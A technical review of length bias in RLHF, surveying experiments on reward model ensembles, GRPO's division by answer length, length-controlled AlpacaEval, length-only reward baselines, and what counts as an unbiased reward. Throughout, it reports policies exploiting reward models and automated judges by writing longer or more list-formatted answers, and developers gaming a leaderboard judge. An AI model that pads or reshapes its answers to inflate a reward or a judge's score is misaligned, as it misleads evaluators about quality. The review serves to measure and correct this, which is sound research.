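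The 25 reward models with 770 million parameters had similar accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of sixteen summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Combining five such models in an ensemble improved the results. At 3 billion parameters, with a larger reward model as judge, the ensemble's choices beat the SFT model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model's choices.

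Averaging the scores of five separately pretrained reward models did not prevent length inflation. In the summarization data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but after PPO against the average score, the policy's summaries were about twice as long as before. They also copied more from their source posts, although the preference data favored copying only slightly. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post, allowing for gaps, doubled.

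Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to where ensemble members disagree. Members tend to differ on borderline answers close to the training data, so their disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty there. Far from that data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. RL moves the policy into that region, where the members agree and their disagreement no longer reveals uncertainty.

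The length formula shows why averaging can't help when the members share a length preference. Suppose that five reward models all match the starting example, add the same reward per token, and otherwise vary independently. Averaging preserves the reward per token, so length still rises by 144 tokens for the same β. Averaging does shrink the independent variation, which lowers the KL divergence from 8 to about 5 nats and raises the correlation with length from 0.72 to about 0.92. The correlation would rise less in practice, because the members also share some ability to judge quality. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, which the team also tried, wouldn't reduce the length preference in this example either, because every member adds the same reward per token.

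These results show a large gap between the preference data and the trained policy, but they don't show that optimization alone caused it. A slight skew toward length can grow once when the reward model learns from the data and again when RL maximizes the scores. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model, the skew had already grown before any RL. Eisenstein and colleagues compare the data with the final policies, so the doubling they report includes the effects of both steps.

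In their dialogue experiment, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the data were formatted as lists, so list formatting had no overall advantage to amplify. After RLHF, about half of the policy's replies were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. The reward models must have learned to favor lists, or something that goes with them, from subtler patterns in the data.

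In a third task, the team rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the source article, and PPO made them shorter rather than longer, and less likely to contain numbers. Short, vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong. This result and the harmlessness control described earlier suggest that PPO pushes length in whichever direction the reward favors.

A small amount of optimization can also double the length of answers. Eisenstein and colleagues note that best-of-*n* moves the output distribution by at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, which is about 1.8 for best-of-16. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-16 doubled the length, adding about 290 characters. At 1.8 nats, the formula caps growth at about 1.9 standard deviations, so an increase of that size is possible if the lengths of answers to the same prompt typically have a standard deviation of at least 150 characters.

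### How an algorithm can add length

The argument that optimization adds length concerns GRPO and starts with models that solve maths problems. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model, and the model's answers grew longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a detail of GRPO may have caused part of this growth, which many had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

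GRPO gives each answer in a group an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer, which in effect divides each token's advantage by the answer's length. The table shows the result for four answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the last column divides every advantage by 250, the group's average answer length.

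| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 | +0.0040 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.0040 |
| Incorrect, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.0040 |
| Incorrect, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0040 |

An update raises the probability of tokens with positive weights and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. The two incorrect answers are equally wrong, but GRPO gives each token in the long one only a quarter of the negative weight. Among incorrect answers, the policy therefore shifts toward long ones. Among correct answers the effect reverses, because each token in the short one gets four times the positive weight.

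In this group the two effects cancel. Multiplying an answer's weight by its distance from the average of 250 tokens gives its pull on mean length. This is −1.5 for the short correct answer and +1.5 for the short incorrect one, and +0.375 for the long correct answer and −0.375 for the long incorrect one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly calls the effect on GRPO training "not very significant" because correct and incorrect answers generally balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. So dividing by length does not have to raise the average, even though it separates the lengths of correct and incorrect answers.

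### Evidence from maths training

Liu and colleagues tested their argument with a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which replaces the division by answer length with a constant. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition maths with each algorithm, using a program that checked only the final answer to set the reward. At first, answers grew longer with both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar.

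The checker in this experiment could not have had a length bias, because it scored only the final answer. The drift formula predicts the growth that both algorithms share if longer solutions are more often correct. The extra growth under GRPO is more likely to come from the algorithm itself. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much weight easy and hard problems get.

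Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, measured the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers grew only slightly. Incorrect answers shortened at first, then grew substantially, and accounted for most of the growth.

Wrong answers may also grow longer because the puzzles the model still gets wrong late in training are the hard ones, which may call for longer attempts. Samineni and colleagues ran a version that helps rule this out. It trained only on correct answers and also reduced the number of wrong ones, but its wrong answers did not become longer. However, it solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, against 71.4% for GRPO, so the two policies differed in more than length. The result also matches the theory only partly.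 *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) says that training on correct answers alone should tend to shorten them, whereas on Countdown the lengths stayed roughly constant.

Samineni and colleagues blame the combination of giving every token in an answer equal credit and scaling by length. The length scaling looks like the more important of the two, because Dr. GRPO still gives every token equal credit but avoids the runaway growth. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that with GRPO's averaging over each answer, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's incorrect answers became much longer than its correct ones. The paper also describes DAPO, an alternative that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that tokens in long and short answers carry equal weight.

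### From checked answers to learned rewards

Dividing by answer length works the same way whether the reward comes from a checker or a reward model. Liu and colleagues also found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the widely used library TRL, although the PPO formula does not include it. The practice predates GRPO, so some earlier PPO results may include its effects, depending on the code used.

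Its effects could be quite different with a learned reward. A reward model gives graded scores, so an answer's effect depends on whether it scores above or below the group's mean, and some answers will fall below the mean however good the policy becomes. If the scores don't depend on length, the pulls should cancel as they did in the group of four, but if longer answers score higher, the pulls reinforce each other.

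If a group has two answers of 100 and 400 tokens, and the reward model scores the longer one higher, the short answer has an advantage of −1 and the long one +1. With the fixed divisor, their combined pull on length is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With GRPO's weights, it is 1.5 + 0.375 = 1.875, which is 56% stronger. If the reward model preferred the short answer instead, the pull toward brevity would also be 56% stronger. In this simple calculation, the division amplifies a learned preference in either direction but doesn't create one. The calculation ignores how a neural network's updates on one prompt affect its answers to others, so only an experiment could confirm this.

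The maths experiments also had no KL penalty, which RLHF usually includes. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero on the grounds that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy drifts. In RLHF, the penalty limits how much any pressure on length can change the policy.

The available RLHF results with GRPO fit this more limited role. Lamparth and colleagues saw answers grow by only about 6% with GRPO and no length penalty, so the algorithm does not always inflate length. Li and colleagues found that plain GRPO doubled the answer length of their Qwen3-8B policy. When they changed how they computed the reward, using a method called GR³, the average rose by only 7 tokens, while the score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8. With GR³, length rose early in training and then fell, whereas with plain GRPO it climbed throughout. This suggests that the reward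 caused most of the doubling, though the changed reward could also have offset a tendency of the algorithm to lengthen answers.

A more direct test would train the same policy against the same reward model twice, once with GRPO's division by length and once with a fixed divisor. Any difference in length growth between the runs would come from the algorithm and should not count as evidence of length bias in the reward model. The remaining growth would still include whatever a perfect reward would have added, which depends on how often the longer answer is better.

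## The view that longer answers are partly better answers

An answer that covers a second case or warns of a common mistake needs more tokens than one that doesn't, so a policy that learns to include such things will write longer answers. Growth in length is *earned* to the extent that careful judges would want the added text. If some of the growth is earned, length inflation overstates the reward model's bias, even when the reward model alone caused the growth.

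### What remained after adjusting for length

The oldest evidence is the length correction by Stiennon and colleagues, after which labelers still preferred the largest RL model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Without it, the figure was only about five points higher. For the adjustment, the team fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = a_A - a_B + c \log \frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

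Here *a* is a constant for each source of summaries, *L* is the length of a summary, and *c* measures how strongly the choices follow length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the predicted preference at equal length. About two thirds of the RL model's advantage over the supervised model also remained after the adjustment. The RL model still did better when the team compared summaries within each length range.

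The third associated with length may still reflect better summaries. Labelers also rated the summaries separately for accuracy, coherence and coverage, which is the share of the post's important information that a summary includes. The RL model improved on all of these, but most on coverage. Covering more of a post usually takes more words, so the regression probably attributed some of the labelers' preference for coverage to length. Careless labeling probably doesn't explain why they preferred fuller summaries, because the team trained them closely. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

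This reward model also had a length bias. When an improving edit made a summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version less often than human evaluators did, as described earlier. But when an improving edit made a summary longer, the model and the evaluators both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. Evidence of bias in a reward model therefore doesn't mean that all the extra length it causes is unjustified.

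On news articles, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the RL model's summaries, which were about half as long as the human-written ones, received higher ratings once the team controlled for length. The two sets of summaries barely overlapped in length, so this result relies on extrapolation. The human-written summaries were also a weak standard, since labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to them.

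### Desirability and information mass

A longer answer could win because of its length or because of its content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the two by treating judged quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. *Desirability* is the probability that a judge accepts an answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone but not on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy given the prompt, and it grows with length. Because the sum adds a probability to an entropy, it works better as a rough description of what affects judged quality than as a formula to fit.

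They tested desirability and information mass with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, on the 805 prompts of the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. To vary desirability, they had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. All of these lost to the ordinary answers more often than they won. So did ordinary answers repeated three times, which tripled the length without adding information. Repetition also makes an answer look broken, so that result can't show how GPT-4 would treat harmless padding. To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

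People preferred the concise answer to the ordinary one only 10.8% of the time and the detailed answer 61.6% of the time. This was the same pattern as GPT-4's 16.0% and 65.8%, though people were if anything less favorable to concise answers. Hu and colleagues then replaced the ordinary answer with one from the same 200-word range as the answer being tested. The human win rates changed to 29.6% for concise answers and 56.0% for detailed ones, which cut the gap between the two styles from 51 points to 26. About half of the gap was therefore associated with length. Some of the rest may be too, because two answers in the same range can still differ by up to 200 words.

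In the same paper, Hu and colleagues report that ten reward models all scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest, which they present as length bias. But their human judges ranked the answers in the same order, so the order alone can't be evidence of bias. The size of the gaps between the scores might be evidence. Treated as Bradley-Terry scores, the averages over the ten models imply that concise answers should beat ordinary ones about 11% of the time, and that detailed answers should do so about 70% of the time. The first figure is almost exactly the human one, and the second is eight percentage points above it. This is only a rough check, because the ten models don't share a scale.

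The paper also measures how much of a training gain remains at similar length. DPO made the answers of Tülu 2, an open chat model, 39% to 45% longer. Its gain in win rate against references of similar length was 68% of its gain against AlpacaEval's fixed references for the 7-billion-parameter model, 79% for the 13-billion one and 84% for the 70-billion one. These shares are close to the two thirds in the summarization study. Singhal and colleagues also found that more than half of the reward gain on Stack remained at similar length.

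### Prompts on which people favor the longer answer

The value of a longer answer presumably depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect people to want detail when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. They argue that corrections that suppress length uniformly across prompts discard a real part of human preference.

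Their own reward model learns how much length should count for each prompt. It has three output layers: *q* scores quality, *l* scores length, and *w* reads only the prompt and sets the weight of the length score:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\, l(x,y)$$

They compared it on WebGPT with a standard reward model and two blanket corrections. The corrections were the length balancing described earlier and ODIN, which trains separate outputs for quality and length and drops the length output before RL. A failure is a case where a reward model scored the rejected answer higher, and the table splits failures by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. The last column is a recalculation that gives both groups equal weight, so that guessing by length gives no advantage.

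| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures, longer answer chosen | Failures, shorter answer chosen | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
| Balanced | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

Both blanket corrections more than doubled the failures on comparisons where annotators had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these comparisons "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by which answer won, not by the kind of question. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer would get all of these right and all the others wrong. Some of the increase would therefore occur with any length correction, because the model would lose comparisons it had got right only by favoring length. When the two groups are weighted equally, the blanket corrections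 do almost as well as the standard model. The adaptive model still leads the other three by two to four points, which modestly supports the idea that the right weight on length varies by prompt.

The policy results also support this view. PPO raised mean length from 198 to 261 with the standard reward model and to 228 with the adaptive one, about half as much growth. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the adaptive policy's answers 37% of the time and the standard policy's 28% of the time, with ties making up the rest. ODIN removed nearly all of the growth, ending at 206, and did about as well as the standard policy overall. It lost 40% to 26% on prompts where annotators had chosen the longer answer and won 30% to 22% on the others. Removing nearly all the growth seems to have hurt on some prompts and helped on others, although a judge biased toward detail would exaggerate the harm.

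### Why preference data can't settle the cause

Suppose every answer in a preference dataset consists only of useful points, each 25 tokens long. One reward model gives 0.5 for each point, and another gives 0.02 for each token. If one answer has four points and another has two, both models score the first answer 1.0 higher. The score differences also match on every other pair, so the two models have equal Bradley-Terry losses, and the losses would stay equal with more data of the same kind. The models' scores differ only when an answer doesn't average 25 tokens per point. If a policy spreads two points over 100 tokens, for example, the first model gives that answer 1.0 and the second gives it 2.0.

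Real answers vary in how densely they pack their content, which helps to separate the effect of making more points from the effect of using more tokens, if someone has counted the points. The effect of any valuable quality that nobody has measured stays mixed with the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues call a trait spurious when an answer's expected true quality doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other traits on a list. Whether length counts as spurious can therefore depend on what the list includes. If the list omits coverage, length may look relevant because it stands in for coverage, and adding coverage may make length look spurious. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that preference data alone cannot fully identify which traits cause quality and which merely accompany it.

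### Three standards for an unbiased reward

Researchers must therefore choose what to count as unbiased, and the egg question from earlier shows how much the choice matters. The ten-token answer, which only gives the time, scored 0.4. The sixty-token answer, which also explains soft and hard yolks, scored 1.2. Suppose that 0.5 of the 0.8 difference is true length bias, at 0.01 for each extra token, and that the other 0.3 is a fair reward for the explanation.

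The strictest standard is zero correlation between reward and length. With only two answers of different lengths, that requires equal scores, so the whole gap of 0.8 counts as bias and a correction would also remove the 0.3 for the explanation. Across a large dataset the standard is looser, because pairs won by the shorter answer can offset this one. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train toward a version of this standard by fitting a small model that predicts the reward from length alone, then training the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. They also question the goal, since people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones.

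*One Bias After Another* instead compares equally correct answers, and aims for length alone to make no difference to their reward. In the maths test described earlier, concise and verbose solutions should therefore beat an incorrect one equally often. If an answer with the wrong time scores 0.1, both egg answers beat it and the reward model passes. If the wrong answer scores 0.6, only the long egg answer beats it and the model fails, although the gap between the two correct answers is 0.8 in both cases. This standard suits maths, where a solution can get longer without becoming more correct, but in chat, two correct answers often differ in how much they help.

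The third standard, which underlies Hu and colleagues' comparison, is whether the reward model agrees with people when answers are the same length. The original two answers differ in length, so the short one is replaced with a sixty-token version that gives the time and then talks about breakfast. This padded answer scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, below the explanation's 1.2. People would presumably also prefer the explanation, so the reward model passes. It would also pass with a bonus of 0.1 per token, because any per-token bonus cancels out when the answers are the same length.

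| Standard | Comparison | Bias found in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation with length | Short answer against long answer | 0.8 |
| Correctness held fixed | Each against a wrong answer scoring 0.1 | None |
| Agreement at matched length | Long answer against padded answer | None |

Only the comparison between the short answer and the padded one reveals the 0.5, because the two differ in length but not in useful content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes a way to generate such pairs for training reward models, along with pairs that have similar lengths but different content. The method depends on careful rewriting, since a padded version that also reads worse or adds a useful detail no longer isolates length.

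### Removing growth without loss

Those who blame the reward model reply that if a correction shortens answers without making them worse, the extra length wasn't improving them. Zhao and colleagues make this case with reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, their correction lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on the rest. They attribute the drop to the model no longer using length as a shortcut, which would also explain much of Bu and colleagues' result.

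They then used each reward model to relabel preference pairs for DPO. With the corrected labels, mean length fell from 254 to 174 tokens, while the win rate against the SFT model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. With Gemma2-9B, length fell from 267 to 189 tokens and the win rate rose from 59.8% to 61.6%. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favor longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain the higher win rates. The GR³ runs described earlier are consistent with these results, since the score rose although length barely grew.

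The reply is sound for the growth that these corrections removed, but it doesn't show that all growth is removable. Bu and colleagues' best policy still wrote about 30 tokens more than its SFT model. A loss after shortening also doesn't prove that the added length was useful. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to their GRPO runs, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on the open-ended trivia questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the policy had started at 192 tokens, so the penalty removed much more than the 12 tokens that RL had added. Without the penalty, accuracy had stayed at its starting level, so those 12 tokens had brought no measurable gain. The penalty also made the policy state its answers with more confidence, which suggests that the training pressure had moved to another trait.

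To separate earned from unearned growth, researchers need people to judge the trained policy's own answers, because those contain the added text. They could cut whatever adds least from each answer until it is as long as the reference model's, then ask people to compare the full and trimmed versions. The judges would need to check or use the answers, since they may mistake length for thoroughness if they only skim, and researchers would need to split the results by type of prompt. The added text was unearned if people have no preference or favor the trimmed version. If they favor the full version, researchers can pass the reward model's score difference through σ to predict how often people should choose it. Any amount by which this prediction exceeds the actual rate measures the bias.

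## Whether a reward for length alone reproduces the gains

If a learned reward model contributes more than a preference for length, a policy trained on it should do better than one trained only to reach a certain length. Singhal and colleagues tested this on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD by replacing the reward model in their PPO pipeline with a token count. The two kinds of policy had about the same win rates against the SFT model.

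### The length-only reward and its controls

The replacement reward is

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where len(*y*) is the answer's length in tokens and *L* is a target length. The reward rises in a straight line to 1 at the target, then falls at the same rate. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens. An answer of 100 tokens, the SFT model's average, earns 100/156 = 0.64, and one of 156 tokens earns 1. An answer of 230 tokens, the average after PPO with the learned reward, earns only 0.53.

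The reward therefore does not favor unlimited length. The targets on RLCD and Stack were 120 and 250 tokens. The team chose all three targets because they let answers grow as desired without becoming too long, so the baseline includes a human decision about sensible length. On WebGPT, though, PPO training cut answers off at 156 tokens. If the length-only run used the same cap, the policy never wrote an answer long enough to lose reward.

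The team added two controls. The first was length-only PPO without the KL penalty. In the second, which involved no training, the SFT model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the team kept the longest. Each table cell gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model, as judged by the simulated annotators on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
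| SFT model | 100, – | 203, – | 59, – |
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The win rates for the learned and length-only rewards differ by one or two points, which could easily be due to chance, and the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either reward. The margin also excludes variation between training runs, which can be large in RL.

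### Shorter answers that won more often

On Stack, every method that produced answers of about 250 tokens, including picking the longest of eight answers, won 57% to 59% of comparisons. Selecting for length without any training was enough to get the whole gain on this metric.

The results on WebGPT and RLCD are more puzzling. On WebGPT, the longest-of-8 answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest-of-8 answers were also longer and won less often. If the annotators had judged only by length, the longest-of-8 answers would have won more often, so training on the length-only reward must have improved something besides length.

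Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or broken text is improbable under the SFT model, so lengthening answers that way incurs a large penalty. The policy may have had to write more descriptive answers instead. The runs without the penalty fit this idea on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers grew to more than 160 tokens but did not win significantly more often than the SFT model's.

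The hypothesis is less convincing as an explanation of why the length-only policy beat the longest-of-8 baseline, whose answers all came from the SFT model. In the formula given earlier for the optimal policy, a length-only reward makes the factor e^(*R\**/β) the same for any two answers of equal length. The optimal policy therefore changes how often each length occurs, but at any given length its answers to a prompt have the same distribution as the SFT model's. Its 118-token answers, for example, would be no better than the SFT model's.

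Any improvement at a given length must therefore have come from PPO not reaching that optimum, and it does seem to have stopped well short. With the paper's standard β of 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a 156-token answer against a 100-token one by e^9, or about 8,000. That should have brought the average length much closer to 156 tokens than the 118 that PPO reached.

It is unclear how an incomplete optimization could improve the answers. PPO changes weights that all prompts share, so the policy may have learned a general pattern, such as adding an explanation. The longest of eight random samples, by contrast, may often be a rambling one. PPO may also have made sampling less random, which would reduce mistakes. Singhal and colleagues did not test either possibility.

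The control without the KL penalty is also hard to interpret. On RLCD it averaged 163 tokens, well past its target of 120. An answer of that length gets a reward of 0.64, while one of 98 tokens, the average with the penalty, gets 0.82. Removing the penalty should have made it easier to optimize the length reward, but the policy missed its target by more than it did with the penalty. The training may have been unstable, or the higher token limit at evaluation may have allowed longer answers. The control suggests that the penalty mattered, but it doesn't support the proposed explanation.

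### How much the result supports

In this experiment, the three reward models barely did better on this metric than a formula that ignores an answer's content. Singhal and colleagues also conclude that a higher win rate than the SFT model's is not enough to show that RLHF worked as intended. This conclusion matters more for later work because it does not depend on how good the reward models of 2023 were.

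The experiment does not show that length was all PPO learned from the reward models. Two policies can reach the same win rate in different ways, and on WebGPT these two wrote answers of very different lengths. One might have won on prompts that needed more facts and the other on prompts that needed a clearer explanation. Comparing each policy only with the SFT model would not reveal this difference, and Singhal and colleagues do not report comparing the two policies directly.

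A length-only reward can produce a win rate similar to that of ordinary RLHF, but this doesn't establish what produced the gains there. Later papers have sometimes overstated the result. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, cites it as evidence that length is "most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting".

The length-only baseline tests how much a reward model adds beyond length, not how biased it is toward length. A reward model could add a great deal and still score long answers too highly. It could also fail to beat the baseline despite having no length bias, if it had learned little about quality.

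Finally, the experiment does not show that people would have agreed with the win rates. The twelve simulated annotators, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, may favor longer answers. The longest-of-8 results on WebGPT and RLCD suggest that length alone did not decide the comparisons, but the annotators could still prefer the longer of two well-written answers.

### Length bias in automated judges

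The clearest early measurements come from AlpacaEval, in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The designers did not correct for length at first, because people in the data they had analyzed showed similar biases. Once developers were competing on the public leaderboard, it became clear that they could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

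In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told six models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% with ordinary answers to 24.4% with detailed ones.

Some of this swing may be justified. Hu and colleagues found that length affects such evaluations through the amount of information in an answer, and users may want that information. Still, a one-line instruction that adds nothing to a model's knowledge can raise its score considerably, and RL could raise its win rate in the same way.

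### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, in which the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

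The difference θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length, where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how strongly the judge's choices vary with them. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ coefficients allow difficulty to affect the two models differently. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's average prediction over instructions with the length term set to zero.

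Suppose the model is slightly worse than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.2, and φ = 0.8. On an instruction of neutral difficulty where the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61. The total is 0.41, which gives the model a 60% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers that chance to σ(−0.2), or 45%, which turns an apparent win into a narrow loss.

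With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed instructions. The correction also brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the uncorrected judge gave length more weight than Arena users did, although the evidence that the correlation improved is not quite conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena users may also favor surface features, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, so closer agreement with their votes doesn't mean the judge is unbiased.

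The regression can also give the wrong result when length coincides with another reason for winning or losing. If a developer cuts most answers down to a few characters, the answers lose because they are broken, but the regression can attribute the losses to length. GPT-4 answers cut in this way won 3.7% of comparisons before the correction and 25.9% after it. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes ambiguous effects to the model before length. The penalty reduced the corrected win rate from 25.9% to 12.2%.

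That safeguard causes a problem in RLHF experiments. If RL makes nearly every answer longer than the SFT model's by a similar amount, a regression on those comparisons can't easily separate the effect of length from the effect of training. The penalty on φ would then leave part of the judge's length bias in the trained policy's score. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy came close to this, since few of its answers were as short as the SFT model's. When lengths overlap so little, comparing answers of matched length is safer than using the regression.

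### The nearest experiments since

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the length-only run alongside a current reward model, but several later experiments test parts of the idea.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer and penalizes answers that are too short. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO raised its average score on four chat benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Random rewards raised it to only 35.3 and made a smaller model worse.

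BLEU, a simple formula, nearly matched a reward model much better than those of 2023. But BLEU compares each response with a good answer to the prompt, so it carries information about content that a token count lacks. The random-reward run, a control that Singhal and colleagues did not have, shows that GRPO training did not improve these models' chat answers when the reward carried no information.

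Chang and colleagues also found that always choosing the longer answer agreed with Chatbot Arena votes 65.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the Skywork reward model. But ranking answers more accurately than a length rule does not guarantee that a reward model will produce a better policy than a length-only reward. The RLCD reward model of 2023 had a larger lead over the same rule on its own test data, 80% against 63.1%, and PPO with it still did no better than PPO with the length-only reward.

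In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about current reward models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO without a KL penalty. One run used chat prompts and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and another maths problems and a program that checked the final answer. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 61.2% for the reward-model run and 29.9% for the checker run. The reward-model run also produced longer answers, but on Arena-Hard, adjusting for length and formatting lowered its win rate only from 79.4% to 77.0%, against 62.8% for the checker run.

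A third run used the same maths problems with the reward model. Its median answer on AlpacaEval was 400 tokens, shorter than the checker run's, yet its length-controlled win rate was higher, at 34.3%. Yin and colleagues also found that the run on chat prompts raised accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 from 71.6% to 79.2%, although none of the RL runs changed the length of MATH500 solutions much. These gains are hard to attribute to longer answers.

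They make it unlikely that a length-only reward would match this reward model, but they don't rule it out. The starting model was a base model that scored only 4.3% on AlpacaEval, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. A reward that peaks at a target length might improve such a model considerably just by teaching it to stop. Without a length-only run, nobody knows how much of the gain from 4.3% to 61.2% required a reward model.

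*ToolRL* (2025) rewarded length itself when training a model to use software tools. The reward grew with the length of the model's reasoning, with a target of 512 tokens. Reasoning became longer, but the paper describes the impact as minimal. *ToolRL* combined this reward with others for correctness and format, so the experiment can't show what a length reward would achieve alone.

### How to run the baseline with a current reward model

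A current version should start from one SFT or instruction-tuned policy and change only the reward. The table lists the comparisons it would need.

| Method | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| RL with the learned reward | The policy under test |
| RL with a length-only reward | Shows what growth in length achieves without information about content |
| RL with a random or constant reward | Shows what training does when the reward carries no information |
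| Longest-of-*n* from the starting policy | Shows what longer answers achieve without training |

A test of a length-only reward also needs a control whose reward carries no information about the answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PPO to train a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems. The model never solved any of them, so every answer received the same reward of −0.5, and the training loss fell as the answers grew longer. PPO may therefore change length even when the reward is constant, and an experimenter could mistake this for an effect of the length-only reward. With GRPO, a constant reward would have no effect because each answer's reward would equal its group's average, so the control has to use random rewards.

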